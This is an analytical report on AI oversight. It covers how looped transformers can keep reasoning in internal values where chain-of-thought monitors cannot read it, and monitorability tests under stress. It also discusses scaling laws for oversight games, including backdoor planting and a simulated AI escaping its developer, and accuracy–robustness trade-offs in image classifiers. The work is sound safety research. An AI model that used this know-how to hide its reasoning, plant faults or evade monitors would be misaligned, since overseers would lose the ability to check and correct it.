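None of the AI results of 2026 settled whether TC⁰ differs from P. In October, an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but that hypothesis concerned how long the hardest search problems take. Anthropic's Claude proved Valiant's conjecture with an argument that passed checks in the proof-checking language Lean, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. That conjecture is about circuits that add and multiply. The closest result is a lower bound in an OpenAI preprint, reported in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, two researchers who read the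 preprint, concluded that its argument implies that checking a list for duplicates takes at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* logic gates for some positive *a*. The preprint's computer-checked part does not fully cover this bound, so it is less secure than the other two results. To separate TC⁰ from P, someone would have to find a problem in P that needs more than any polynomial number of gates at fixed depth, which *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls "a central open problem". P versus NP was also still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), and a proof that P and NP differ would not by itself separate TC⁰ from P.

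The limit on shallow models is fully proved in one setting. If every number in the model has a fixed number of bits, the model can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates, even if it writes about log *n* tokens. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

### How looping loosens the tie

A looped model runs its *L* layers *T* times before it writes each token. Every pass uses the same weights, so the effective depth rises to *LT* without adding parameters. If only some of the layers repeat, the effective depth is the number of fixed layers plus *T* times the number of repeated ones. In the example with 3,840 ordered steps, a 48-layer model that loops eight times has an effective depth of 384 and needs to write 10 tokens instead of 80. The other intermediate results stay in its internal values,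 where a monitor that reads text cannot see them.

Zhou and Lu (2026) proved in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* that this saving is possible for general-purpose computation. They start from a known method in which a transformer imitates any Turing machine by writing one token per simulated step. Their looped version simulates one step per loop, so with *T* loops, each token covers *T* steps. A simulation that took a million tokens would take 10,000 with 100 loops. The program's memory use limits the number of loops. The model must also begin with certain values already stored, and the proof does not count the work of storing them.

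However, a looped model with a fixed number of loops is still a transformer of fixed depth, so under the theory it belongs to the same class as an ordinary transformer. Looping eight times reduces the written reasoning a problem requires by at most a factor of eight, and a problem eight times as long would need as much as before. The number of loops would have to grow with the problem for capability to become fully independent of written reasoning.

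Training may not find such solutions. Zhou and Lu conjecture that models will have trouble learning to use many loops, because ordinary training gives direct feedback only on the tokens a model writes, not on the steps between them.

### Running the same model at greater depth

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested ByteDance's Ouro models, which let a user choose the number of loops at run time. One model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and the other has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers. Wang and colleagues ran both at the default four loops, then at six and eight. Going from four loops to eight raised the larger model's effective depth from 192 layers to 384.

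They used eight tasks from MonitorBench. In five, the prompt includes the right answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it includes an extra condition that the model should take into account. The monitor, another language model, reads the response and judges whether the model acknowledged the added information and relied on it.

The score divides the share of right answers that the monitor attributes to the added information by the smallest share that must be due to it. If at least three quarters of a model's right answers must depend on the guess, and the monitor attributes 60 per cent of them to it, the score is 0.60/0.75, or 80 per cent. Scores above 100 per cent count as 100. Unlike OpenAI's measure, this score does not penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100 per cent.

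With no pressure on the model to hide anything, average scores barely moved. These are the percentages when the monitor sees the whole response:

| Task | 2.6 billion, 4 loops | 2.6 billion, 8 loops | 1.4 billion, 4 loops | 1.4 billion, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 57.1 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 62.4 |
| Safety | 31.7 | 38.5 | 35.2 | 29.0 |
| Engineering | 61.0 | 54.3 | 78.3 | 68.8 |
| Logic | 83.4 | 83.3 | 78.8 | 65.9 |
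| Science | 64.8 | 51.0 | 57.0 | 44.3 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 74.7 | 74.8 | 73.5 | 71.3 |

The larger model's average held steady even though some scores rose and others fell by about 14 points. Both models became much easier to monitor on health questions and much harder to monitor on science questions. Since this happened at both sizes, it is probably not all noise. The three tasks missing from the table scored above 99 per cent at every depth, so they had almost no room to rise, and they dilute any change in the others. A different choice of subjects could easily have made the average rise or fall.

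Wang and colleagues also ran stress tests, which check whether monitorability holds up under adversarial conditions. In these tests, scores fell clearly with depth on the logic, science and engineering tasks but showed no consistent decline on the other five. In the examples they examined from the tasks where scores fell, the model at deeper settings more often treated the user's guess as a check on its own work, or left it out. If the model used the guess only as a check, a monitor that does not attribute the answer to the guess misses little, so some of the fall may not be a loss of oversight.

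### What the loop experiment tests

Changing the loop count is close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, because the weights, training data and questions stay the same. Any difference in the results that is larger than the noise must therefore come from the change in loop count.

The results are somewhat noisy because the models answered each question only four times in each condition. Wang and colleagues scored only questions on which the added information seemed to help. If the information made no difference and the model was right half the time, a question would still have about a 36 per cent chance of passing that filter. But to compare loop depths, they required a question to pass at all three depths, which lowers the chance to about 5 per cent.

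A more serious limitation is that extra loops did not make the models much more capable. On the original questions, without the added information, the larger model's pass rate rose from 34.7 to 36.7 per cent and the smaller one's from 27.0 to 28.1. The models also wrote about as much as before. In the standard setting, the larger one averaged 3,370 tokens at four loops and 3,319 at eight, although the computation per token had doubled.

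According to the serial-depth argument, looping harms oversight by letting a model do more work silently and so write less. In this experiment, neither the amount of silent work nor the amount of writing changed much, probably because the developers had tuned the weights for around four loops and later passes had little useful to do. The experiment shows that extra loops can alter what a model reveals even when its capability and the length of its reasoning stay about the same. It provides little evidence about a model trained to use the extra depth, which is the case that matters for Astra.

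Wang and colleagues checked whether changes in length or pass rate could explain the changes in monitorability under stress, using 32 combinations of model, task and test. The correlations were 0.25 for length and −0.13 for pass rate, and neither was statistically significant. With 32 cases, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant, so a moderate link with length is still possible.

### Matching looped and ordinary models

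Wang and colleagues also compared a model that always loops, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary ones. Nanbeige has 22 layers and runs them twice, for an effective depth of 44. The scores here are averages over the eight tasks in the standard setting, when the monitor sees only the chain of thought:

| Model | Matched on | Effective depth | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | (looped model) | 44 | 81.4% |
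| Qwen3.5-4B | parameters | 32 | 70.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | parameters | 42 | 72.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | layer count | 24 | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | layer count | 24 | 66.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | effective depth | 40 | 73.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | effective depth | 47 | 76.9% |

The looped model scored highest and did about as well as or better than most of the others under stress. But its lead depends on the safety and science tasks. Without those two, GLM-4.7-Flash would average about 88 per cent and Nanbeige about 87.

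If looping affects monitorability only by making a model deeper, a looped model should score about the same as an ordinary model of equal effective depth. Comparing Nanbeige with the 40-layer and 47-layer models therefore cannot provide evidence against the serial-depth argument. The two 24-layer models provide a better test because Nanbeige has nearly twice their effective depth. Nanbeige scored at least 14 points higher than both, whereas the serial-depth argument predicts that it should score lower.

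But these models come from developers who used different data and post-training, and the ordinary models' scores differ by as much as 11 points. Because only one model in the comparison is looped, the effect of looping can't be separated from the effect of Nanbeige's data and post-training. The figures still make a very large effect unlikely. If running the layers twice lowered monitorability by 10 points, the same model without looping would have scored about 91 per cent, far above any of the six. A drop of two or three points could easily go unnoticed, and so could the effects of looping many more times.

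The comparison includes a wider range of models than the Ouro experiment, but the models differ in many ways. Neither experiment matched the models on capability.

### An experiment that could decide it

A developer would have to train looped and ordinary models from scratch at several sizes, using the same data and the same amount of computation. Running the same layers four times takes four times as much computation per token, so the developer would have to shrink something else to keep the total equal.

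One option is to make the layers narrower. Computation per token is roughly proportional to effective depth times the square of the width (leaving out the part that grows with the length of the text). These three designs therefore need about the same amount:

| Design | Distinct layers | Passes | Effective depth | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 48 | 1 | 48 | 2,048 | 2.4 billion |
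| Deep | 192 | 1 | 192 | 1,024 | 2.4 billion |
| Looped | 48 | 4 | 192 | 1,024 | 0.6 billion |

In a comparison of only the shallow and looped designs, a difference in monitorability could come from depth or from reusing weights. The deep design is as deep as the looped one but has separate weights for each layer, so a difference in monitorability between those two would come from reusing weights, which also reduces the number of parameters.

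All the models would then need the same post-training, with several runs at each size. The researchers could vary reasoning effort to find settings with equal pass rates, as OpenAI did in 2025, and retest the matched pairs on new problems. They should also measure how well each model performs without writing out its reasoning. If the looped models do no better than the shallow ones on this test, they have not learned to use the loops, and equal monitorability would be no more informative than it is for Ouro.

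These invented scores show three clear patterns that could emerge, with monitorability at a capability of 50 and then of 70:

| Pattern | Shallow | Deep | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters | 0.80, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.65 |
| Depth matters | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65, 0.65 |
| Looping matters | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.65, 0.65 |

In the top row, monitorability falls by the same amount in every design as capability rises. The trade-off would then have held through a deliberate change of architecture, which is the kind of evidence needed to call it a law. That evidence would still cover only transformers trained on that data, and the trade-off might not hold with new data or a training stage that rewards informative reasoning.

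If depth matters, a developer can avoid the loss by building wide, shallow models. How much this helps depends on how much more computation a shallow model needs to reach a capability of 70. If the extra computation were a constant multiple, a developer could choose to accept it as an oversight tax. If the multiple grew with capability, the most capable model anyone could afford would always be a deep one that is harder to monitor, even though no single architecture caused this.

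If only looping reduces monitorability, the trade-off is specific to that design, and developers could avoid it by keeping ordinary layers and giving up any efficiency or memory savings from looping. The results could well be mixed. For instance, monitorability might fall as capability rises in all three designs, but fastest in the looped one. In that case, within the range tested, part of the loss would come with capability, and developers could avoid the rest by not using loops.

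All three patterns concern written reasoning, but an overseer might be able to read a looped model's internal values instead. Fatima tried this in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, using a recurrent-depth model with 2.3 million parameters, trained on a task whose input leaked information about the reward. Probes at every loop detected the leak perfectly, but so did probes on the model before reinforcement learning and probes on the input alone. Since the leak was already visible in the input, the perfect scores were not evidence that the probes had read any of the model's reasoning.

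## Oversight games: fitting a scaling curve to weak overseers and strong models

In most of the experiments so far, the overseer stayed the same while the models under it changed. But overseers improve too, since developers can use each new model to check the next one. Whether oversight gets harder depends on which side gains more from a rise in capability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this with games in which one language model oversees another that is trying to get past it. Scalable oversight means methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

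### Scores from win rates

The study uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In each game, every model gets two scores, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the overseen side. If the overseer's score is *O* and the overseen model's is *M*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*M* − *O*)/400)).

If the scores are equal, the overseer's chance of winning is one half. If the overseen model is 400 points ahead, it is 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Each further 400 points divides the overseer's odds by ten, so an overseer 800 points behind wins about one game in a hundred. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 50 points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

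Every model played every other in both roles. With 14 models that gives 196 win rates, and a program finds the 28 scores, one per model in each role, that best predict them. Using one score per role assumes that an overseer that does better than another against one opponent will do better against all of them. A monitor with a blind spot for models from its own family, which AISI suspected in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, would break that assumption.

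Engels and colleagues measured each model's general capability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's preferences between models' answers. The scores ranged from 1,103 for a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters to 1,377 for GPT-4o. Arena scores are also Elo scores, but an Arena point and an oversight-game point are different units. The study's main question is how many game points a model gains, in each role, per Arena point.

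### Why the curve has a plateau at each end

A model too weak to follow the rules of a game will keep losing even if it improves a little. At the other end, a model that already plays perfectly has nothing left to gain. Between these levels, Engels and colleagues assume for simplicity that the game score rises in a straight line. For general capability *g*, the score is

*E*₁ when *g* ≤ *g*₁

*E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁) when *g*₁ < *g* < *g*₂

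*E*₂ when *g* ≥ *g*₂.

The slope *α* is the number of game points gained per point of general capability. For example, suppose the low plateau is at 800, the slope is 1.5, and the line runs between Arena scores of 1,150 and 1,300. A model at 1,200 then scores 875 in the game, and every model above 1,300 scores 1,025.

Engels and colleagues checked this shape on a version of Nim, in which two players take turns counting upwards by one to four numbers and whoever says "21" wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and the programs played each other. All three parts of the curve appeared, with some outliers at the weak end, which the researchers think may be because Arena gives higher scores for answers that people like. At the top of the curve, first players scored higher than second players, as expected, because whoever starts can always win with perfect play.

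Nim is a good check on the method but weak evidence about oversight. It has a perfect strategy, so the upper plateau has to appear once models can find it. For a task like finding faults in code, nobody knows where the plateau lies or whether the overseer would reach it before the model it oversees.

### Four games and their slopes

In Mafia, five players try to identify a sixth secretly working against them. In Debate, a judge reads arguments for two opposing answers and picks one. In Backdoor Code, one model plants a hidden fault in a program and a second model tries to notice it. In Wargames, a simulated AI system tries to escape from its developer while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides who won.

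| Game | Models | Overseer's slope | Overseen model's slope | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 14 | steeper | positive | 13.5% |
| Debate | 13 | positive | about zero | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 14 | nearly flat | steep | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 13 | steeper | positive | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues plot the slopes but don't list them as numbers. Two of the games have 13 models each because one model often refused to play Wargames and another was no longer available for Debate. The success rates in the abstract of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* are calculated from the fitted lines for an overseer facing a model 400 Arena points above it. No two models in the study played such a match, because the strongest was only 274 points above the weakest.

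The calculation also allows for nested oversight, in which an overseer supervises a slightly stronger model, which then supervises a stronger one, and so on up to the strongest model. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Whether the extra steps help depends on the game. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the overseer would win half the time against an equally capable model. Against a model 400 points stronger, it wins 9.1 per cent of the time in one step but only 5.8 per cent in two steps of 200 points, since each succeeds 24 per cent of the time. Now suppose the game favours the overseer by 400 points at equal capability. Across the same 400-point gap, one step succeeds 50 per cent of the time, two steps 58 per cent and three steps 56 per cent, so two is best.

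The rates in the table use the best number of steps for each game. They assume that neither side reaches a plateau and that the steps succeed or fail independently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that an error at one step could make errors at the next more likely. Debate's rate looks much better than the others, but a judge who picked at random in that game would be right half the time.

### What the slopes mean for a trade-off

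Let the overseer have capability *g* and the overseen model *g* + *d*, so that *d* is the capability gap. Write *m*_O for the overseer's slope and *m*_M for the overseen model's. Away from the plateaus, the overseer's lead in the game is

*O* − *M* = *A* + (*m*_O − *m*_M)*g* − *m*_M*d*,

where *A* is a constant that depends on the game.

Suppose the overseer's game score rises 0.8 points per point of general capability and the overseen model's rises 1.0. If both models gain 100 points of capability, the overseer's score rises 80 points and its opponent's rises 100, so the overseer falls 20 points relative to its opponent although the capability gap is unchanged. If it had been winning half its games, it would now win 47 per cent. It would win 24 per cent if both models had gained 1,000 points of capability, and 9 per cent if both had gained 2,000. Equal slopes would keep the overseer's odds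 constant, and a steeper slope for the overseer would improve them.

The trade-off is different for a developer with only one trusted overseer. Having that overseer supervise a more capable model widens the gap between them, and each extra point of the model's capability reduces oversight by *m*_M points. This is movement along a frontier, with the game and the overseer held fixed. In Mafia and Wargames, the fitted lines imply that oversight gets harder if only the overseen model improves, but easier if the overseer and the model improve by the same amount.

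A success rate "at a 400-point gap" is therefore incomplete unless the slopes are equal, because otherwise the rate also depends on how capable the overseer is.

With slopes of 0.8 and 1.0, the overseer would have to gain 125 points for every 100 the overseen model gained to keep the odds constant. An overseer that started 300 points behind would have to catch up by the time the other model had gained 1,200 points. After that, it would have to be more capable than the model it oversees.

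The overseen model's slope can be steep even if the model isn't getting better at escaping notice. In Backdoor Code, more capable models more often produced a fault that worked, but the working faults were no harder to detect. Suppose the overseer misses half of all working faults, whichever model wrote them. If the share of attempts that work rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the overseen side's win rate rises from 5 to 45 per cent, a gain of 477 Elo points. If every attempt worked, its win rate would reach only 50 per cent, a further gain of 35 points. Extending the steep part of the line to much stronger models would therefore greatly overestimate their win rate.

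The flat slope in Debate also has a likely explanation. The same model argues both sides, so a more capable debater makes a better case for both the wrong answer and the right one. The flat slope suggests that much of this extra persuasiveness cancels out, which is also the hope behind the theoretical proofs about debate. It doesn't show that capable models are no more persuasive than weak ones.

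### A curve for one game, and a change of protocol

With the same models, the overseer had the steeper slope in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, and the overseen model had it in the fourth game. Capability therefore does not reduce oversight at a single rate. Those three games count against a law that the overseen side always gains more from capability. Only Debate counts against the weaker law that a wider gap always makes oversight harder.

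Some changes to the setup had little effect on the individual curves. Debate gave similar trends on four sets of questions. In Wargames, the researchers limited the number of actions per turn and told the deciding model to be strict, hoping to make the overseen side's score rise more clearly with capability, but the results hardly changed. For Mafia, they tested only one arrangement of players, and they warn that others could change the slopes. They also prompted models to deceive rather than training them to, which may understate what a truly adversarial model could do.

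These are fairly small changes. A new protocol, meaning a different procedure for the overseer to follow or a different way for the two sides to interact, can change what oversight is attainable with the same two models. In this report's terms that is a frontier shift, and it can take more than one form. Here are invented win rates for one overseer under three protocols:

| Protocol | Lead at equal capability | Overseen model's slope | No gap | 200-point gap | 400-point gap |
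|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 1.0 | 64% | 36% | 15% |
| New, with a better start | 200 | 1.0 | 76% | 50% | 24% |
| New, with a gentler slope | 100 | 0.5 | 64% | 50% | 36% |

A test at a gap of 200 points could not distinguish the two new protocols. The one with the better start leaves the overseer 100 points better off at every gap, but each extra point of capability still lowers the overseer's performance by as much as before. The one with the gentler slope halves that drop. If new protocols kept lowering the slope, the trade-off would look like a limit of technique, but the case for a law would be stronger if they all improved only the starting point.

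*The Oversight Gap* (2026) gives an idea of how large such a shift can be. It tested language models as safety monitors on a task that a 20-line program can do perfectly. Seven of the models averaged 58.9 per cent accuracy without a procedure to follow and 83.8 per cent with one. If we treat accuracy as a win rate, as the Debate game does, this is a gain of about 220 Elo points. At a slope of 1, an equal gain from capability alone would have required most of the 274-point range in Engels and colleagues' collection. The paper found no link between a monitor's shortfall and its capability across nine models, but with so few models, only a rank correlation of about 0.7 or more would have been statistically significant.

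There is also some evidence that debate changes the slope. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from one model instead of two, on programming problems. With a judge of 35 billion parameters and debaters of 122 billion, debate scored 0.140 higher than consultancy on a measure of how well the judge separates right solutions from wrong ones. With a judge as large as the debaters, the difference fell to 0.033, mostly because consultancy had improved. So debate helped more when the gap was wide, as in the bottom row of the table. But the comparison covers only two judges from one model family, and it varied the judge's capability, not the debaters'.

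General capability may not be the right quantity for the horizontal axis. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters, with people without relevant expertise and a range of AI models as judges. The capability gap was widest for the human judges and the open models, yet people corrected their judgments through debate while weaker AI models did not. A curve fitted to AI judges could therefore give wrong predictions for human judges at the same capability gap.

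Comparing protocols also requires a common measure, because a win in Mafia is not equivalent to a win in Backdoor Code. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, 2025) proposes the agent score difference, which measures how much a protocol favours a model that tells the truth over one that deceives. Slopes measured in that unit would at least be comparable across protocols.

### Forecasting the next generation

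Predicting new results is a stricter test of a curve than fitting old ones, because nobody can adjust the curve after seeing the answer. Researchers would fit a curve for each role to models released before a set date, then fix the game, the prompts, the measure of capability and the shape of the curve. For each role, they would publish an interval that should contain a new model's score 95 per cent of the time. When the next generation came out, they would play it against several of the old models to put its scores on the same scale, then count how many of those scores fell inside the intervals. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on their boundary between computation and capability.

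The forecast should also beat a simple baseline, such as assuming that new models will do as well as the best old ones. A program estimates all the scores in a game together, so the researchers must leave the new models' matches out of the original fit. Otherwise, the forecast would be based partly on the results it is supposed to predict.

Nobody appears to have published such a forecast of oversight curves for the models of 2026 and then scored it. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the post summarizing the 2025 study of the same name, predicts that a future model could do better as the overseen side than as the overseer in Backdoor Code if performance in neither role plateaus soon. The prediction has no date, capability level or interval, so no particular result would refute it.

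*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) presents preregistered measurements, for which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data. Committing early matters because safety properties do not all change in the same direction as models grow, so researchers who chose their measure afterwards could report either trend. In the earlier work the paper reviews, larger models needed fewer examples in a prompt before they gave in to one kind of attack, but in another study, models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew.

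Researchers could rehearse with the data from 2025 by fitting the curves to the 11 of 14 models with Arena scores below 1,300, then predicting the results for the three above. They already know those results, so they would have to avoid choosing a method because it reproduces them.

### Fourteen points and a long extrapolation

We may learn very little from even a well-designed forecast if its data are sparse. Suppose game scores scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 50 points. Given the Arena scores of the 14 models, the standard error is then about 0.17 for each slope and about 0.24 for the difference between two slopes. Measured slopes of 0.8 for the overseer and 1.0 for the overseen model could easily arise when the true slopes are equal or in the opposite order. Cutting the error in the difference to 0.1 would take about 80 models over the same range of capability.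 A wider range would require fewer models, since doubling the range halves the error.

The intervals for new models would be wider still. For a model 200 points above GPT-4o, the 95 per cent interval for each game score would extend about 170 points either way. If the curve predicted an even match between two such models, the interval for the overseer's win rate would run from about 20 to 80 per cent. Most results would fall inside that interval, so a correct forecast would be only weak evidence for the curve. With a scatter of 20 points, the interval would narrow to between 37 and 63 per cent, and a wider range of results would contradict the forecast.

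All of this assumes the line stays straight. Engels and colleagues chose among a plain line, a line with one plateau and a line with two using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. With 14 points and normally distributed errors, the criterion selects an extra plateau if it reduces the squared error by more than about 13 per cent, and noise can easily produce a reduction of that size.

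Choosing the wrong curve may make no visible difference within the tested range. Suppose the overseer's slope is 0.8, and compare a line that continues with one that levels off at an Arena score of 1,350. At GPT-4o's score of 1,377, they differ by about 22 points, which is too little to detect against a scatter of 50, so data from the 14 models could not distinguish them. At a score 400 points higher, they differ by about 340. If the overseer would win half its games there on the continuing line, it would win about 12 per cent on the flat one.

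Predictions of performance on particular tasks have often failed in this way. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), a meta-analysis of attempts to predict task performance from pretraining loss, found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend. Oversight games require estimating two such trends, one for the overseer and one for the model being overseen, because the quantity of interest is the difference between them.

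Forecasting the next models' scores in the same game would test only whether the curve is a regularity. To test for something closer to a law, researchers would also have to change the protocol and predict the new slopes before measuring them. For instance, if more capable models score higher as the overseen side in Backdoor Code only because they produce more working faults, then counting only working faults should flatten that side's slope. Researchers could record this prediction now and check it on models built after 2025.

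## Image classifiers: a proved trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Some claims of a trade-off rest on a proof instead of a fitted curve, and the best-documented case comes from image classification. In 2018, researchers proved that accuracy and resistance to tampering conflict for one kind of artificial data. Others have since studied whether the same is true of real images.

An image classifier assigns a label, such as "horse", to a picture. In an adversarial attack, somebody changes the picture slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and usually lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for a picture, *y* for its correct label and *ε* for the largest change allowed. Standard accuracy is the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y*. Robust accuracy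 is the probability that

*f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ that differs from *x* by at most *ε* in each colour value.

Robust accuracy can never be higher than standard accuracy, because the unchanged picture is one of the *x*′.

The main defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training program searches for the most damaging change to each picture and then adjusts the classifier to label the changed picture correctly. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured what this does to a CIFAR-10 classifier that scores 92.2 per cent with ordinary training:

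| Largest change allowed | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

The classifier in the bottom row gained 5 points of standard accuracy and lost 4 points of robust accuracy when half of each training batch consisted of unchanged pictures. This looks like movement along a trade-off frontier.

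*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 existing classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. According to one of its fitted formulas, the change to an image needed to fool a classifier is about two thirds smaller at 80 per cent accuracy than at 60 per cent.

### A distribution with a built-in conflict

Tsipras and colleagues invented a data distribution to explain the loss. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. Each example also has *d* weak features, each normally distributed with mean *ηy* and standard deviation 1.

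Suppose *d* is 10,000, *η* is 0.03 and *p* is 0.95. The strong feature matches the label 95 per cent of the time. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9 per cent of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by 2*η*, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*. Their average then points to the wrong label about 99.9 per cent of the time. A change of 0.06 barely affects the strong feature, which is either +1 or −1.

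The theorem is that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − *δ* has a robust accuracy of at most

*pδ*/(1 − *p*)

against an attacker who can change each feature by 2*η* or more. With *p* = 0.95 and *δ* = 0.01, the limit is 0.95 × 0.01/0.05, or 19 per cent.

The proof depends on what the classifier does in the 5 per cent of examples where the strong feature is wrong. A classifier that makes mistakes on at most 1 per cent of all examples can be wrong on at most a fifth of these, so it must go against the strong feature in at least 80 per cent of them.

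Now the attacker reverses the weak features, so that they conflict with the strong feature in the 95 per cent of examples where the strong feature is right. These examples are indistinguishable from natural conflicts, because the shifted weak features have exactly the distribution of the other class. The classifier therefore goes against the strong feature at least 80 per cent of the time, which is a mistake in these examples. It is right on at most 20 per cent of them, or 19 per cent of all examples.

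The algebra also covers the examples where the strong feature is wrong. Let *a* be the classifier's error rate when the strong feature is right and *b* its error rate when the strong feature is wrong, averaged over the two labels. Before the attack, the total error is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which is at most *δ*. After the attack, the accuracy is *pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*. Since *p* is at least one half,

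*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a* ≤ [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *p*)*b* + *pa*] ≤ *pδ*/(1 − *p*).

The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's size, design or amount of training data, so we know the frontier for this distribution almost exactly. With *p* at 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95 per cent on both measures, and each further point of standard accuracy lowers robust accuracy by 19 points.

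The training method still determines where a classifier falls on that frontier. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, when the weak features are slightly more informative, ordinary training of a common type of linear classifier gives a standard accuracy above 99 per cent and a robust accuracy below 1 per cent. Adversarial training gives 95 per cent on both.

### Checking the premise against real images

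The theorem applies because an attacker can make examples of one class look like typical examples of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether this is possible in four image datasets. For each image, they found the nearest one with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any single colour value. An attacker can make two images identical only if they are within 2*ε* of each other.

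| Collection | 2*ε* for the usual attack | Closest training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.200 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.010 | 0.180 |

Colour values here run from 0 to 1, and the last two rows leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

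Yang and colleagues then proved that when classes are separated in this way, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust. Their classifier picks the class nearest to the image. If every possible CIFAR-10 image were at least 0.212 from every image of another class, an attacked image would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the classifier would still be right. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

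However, the proof depends on the distances between all images that could occur, and the measurements cover only collected images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but it weakens their conclusion more than they allow, because a sample from the distribution Tsipras and colleagues invented would pass the same test. With thousands of features, almost any two examples are far apart. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, even the closest two with opposite labels would probably differ by more than 4 in some feature, and an attacker could make them identical only if they were within 0.12 of each other in every feature. The sample would look extremely well separated, although the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust for the distribution it came from.

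Human vision is better evidence that the premise fails for most images. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that researchers choose changes to images that people cannot notice, so a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this argument, noting that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore.

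Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that training technique is part of the problem. One adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93 per cent on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5 per cent on new ones, so it had enough capacity to fit the training images robustly but did not generalise. The researchers then added dropout, a common method that switches off random neurons during training. On new images of house numbers, dropout raised the standard accuracy of one form of robust training from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent and its robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent, a real shift in the frontier.

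### How a shortage of data can look like a trade-off

Raghunathan and colleagues showed that adversarial training can reduce accuracy even when the true rule is perfectly robust. They attribute this to limited data, because a learner has to guess whatever its data don't determine, and extra examples can make that guess worse.

Here is a version of their example with simple numbers. Suppose the true rule is *y* = *u*, and a second input *v* has no effect. The learner picks the smallest coefficients that fit its data. With no data about *u* or *v*, it sets both coefficients to 0. After one correct example, with *u* = 1, *v* = 1 and *y* = 1, it sets both to 0.5. This improves the coefficient of *u* but makes the coefficient of *v* wrong. If *u* has a variance of 1 and *v* has a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. A second example with a different mix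 of *u* and *v* would correct both coefficients and reduce the error to zero.

If this happens with images, more data should shrink the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as they added labelled images. In earlier experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, adversarial training could improve standard accuracy when there were few images, and reduced it only as the training set grew. The two findings are compatible if the gap rises and then falls as data is added. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that this happens in one simple model when the attacker is weak. A researcher who tested only small training sets could therefore see only the rise and mistake it for a law.

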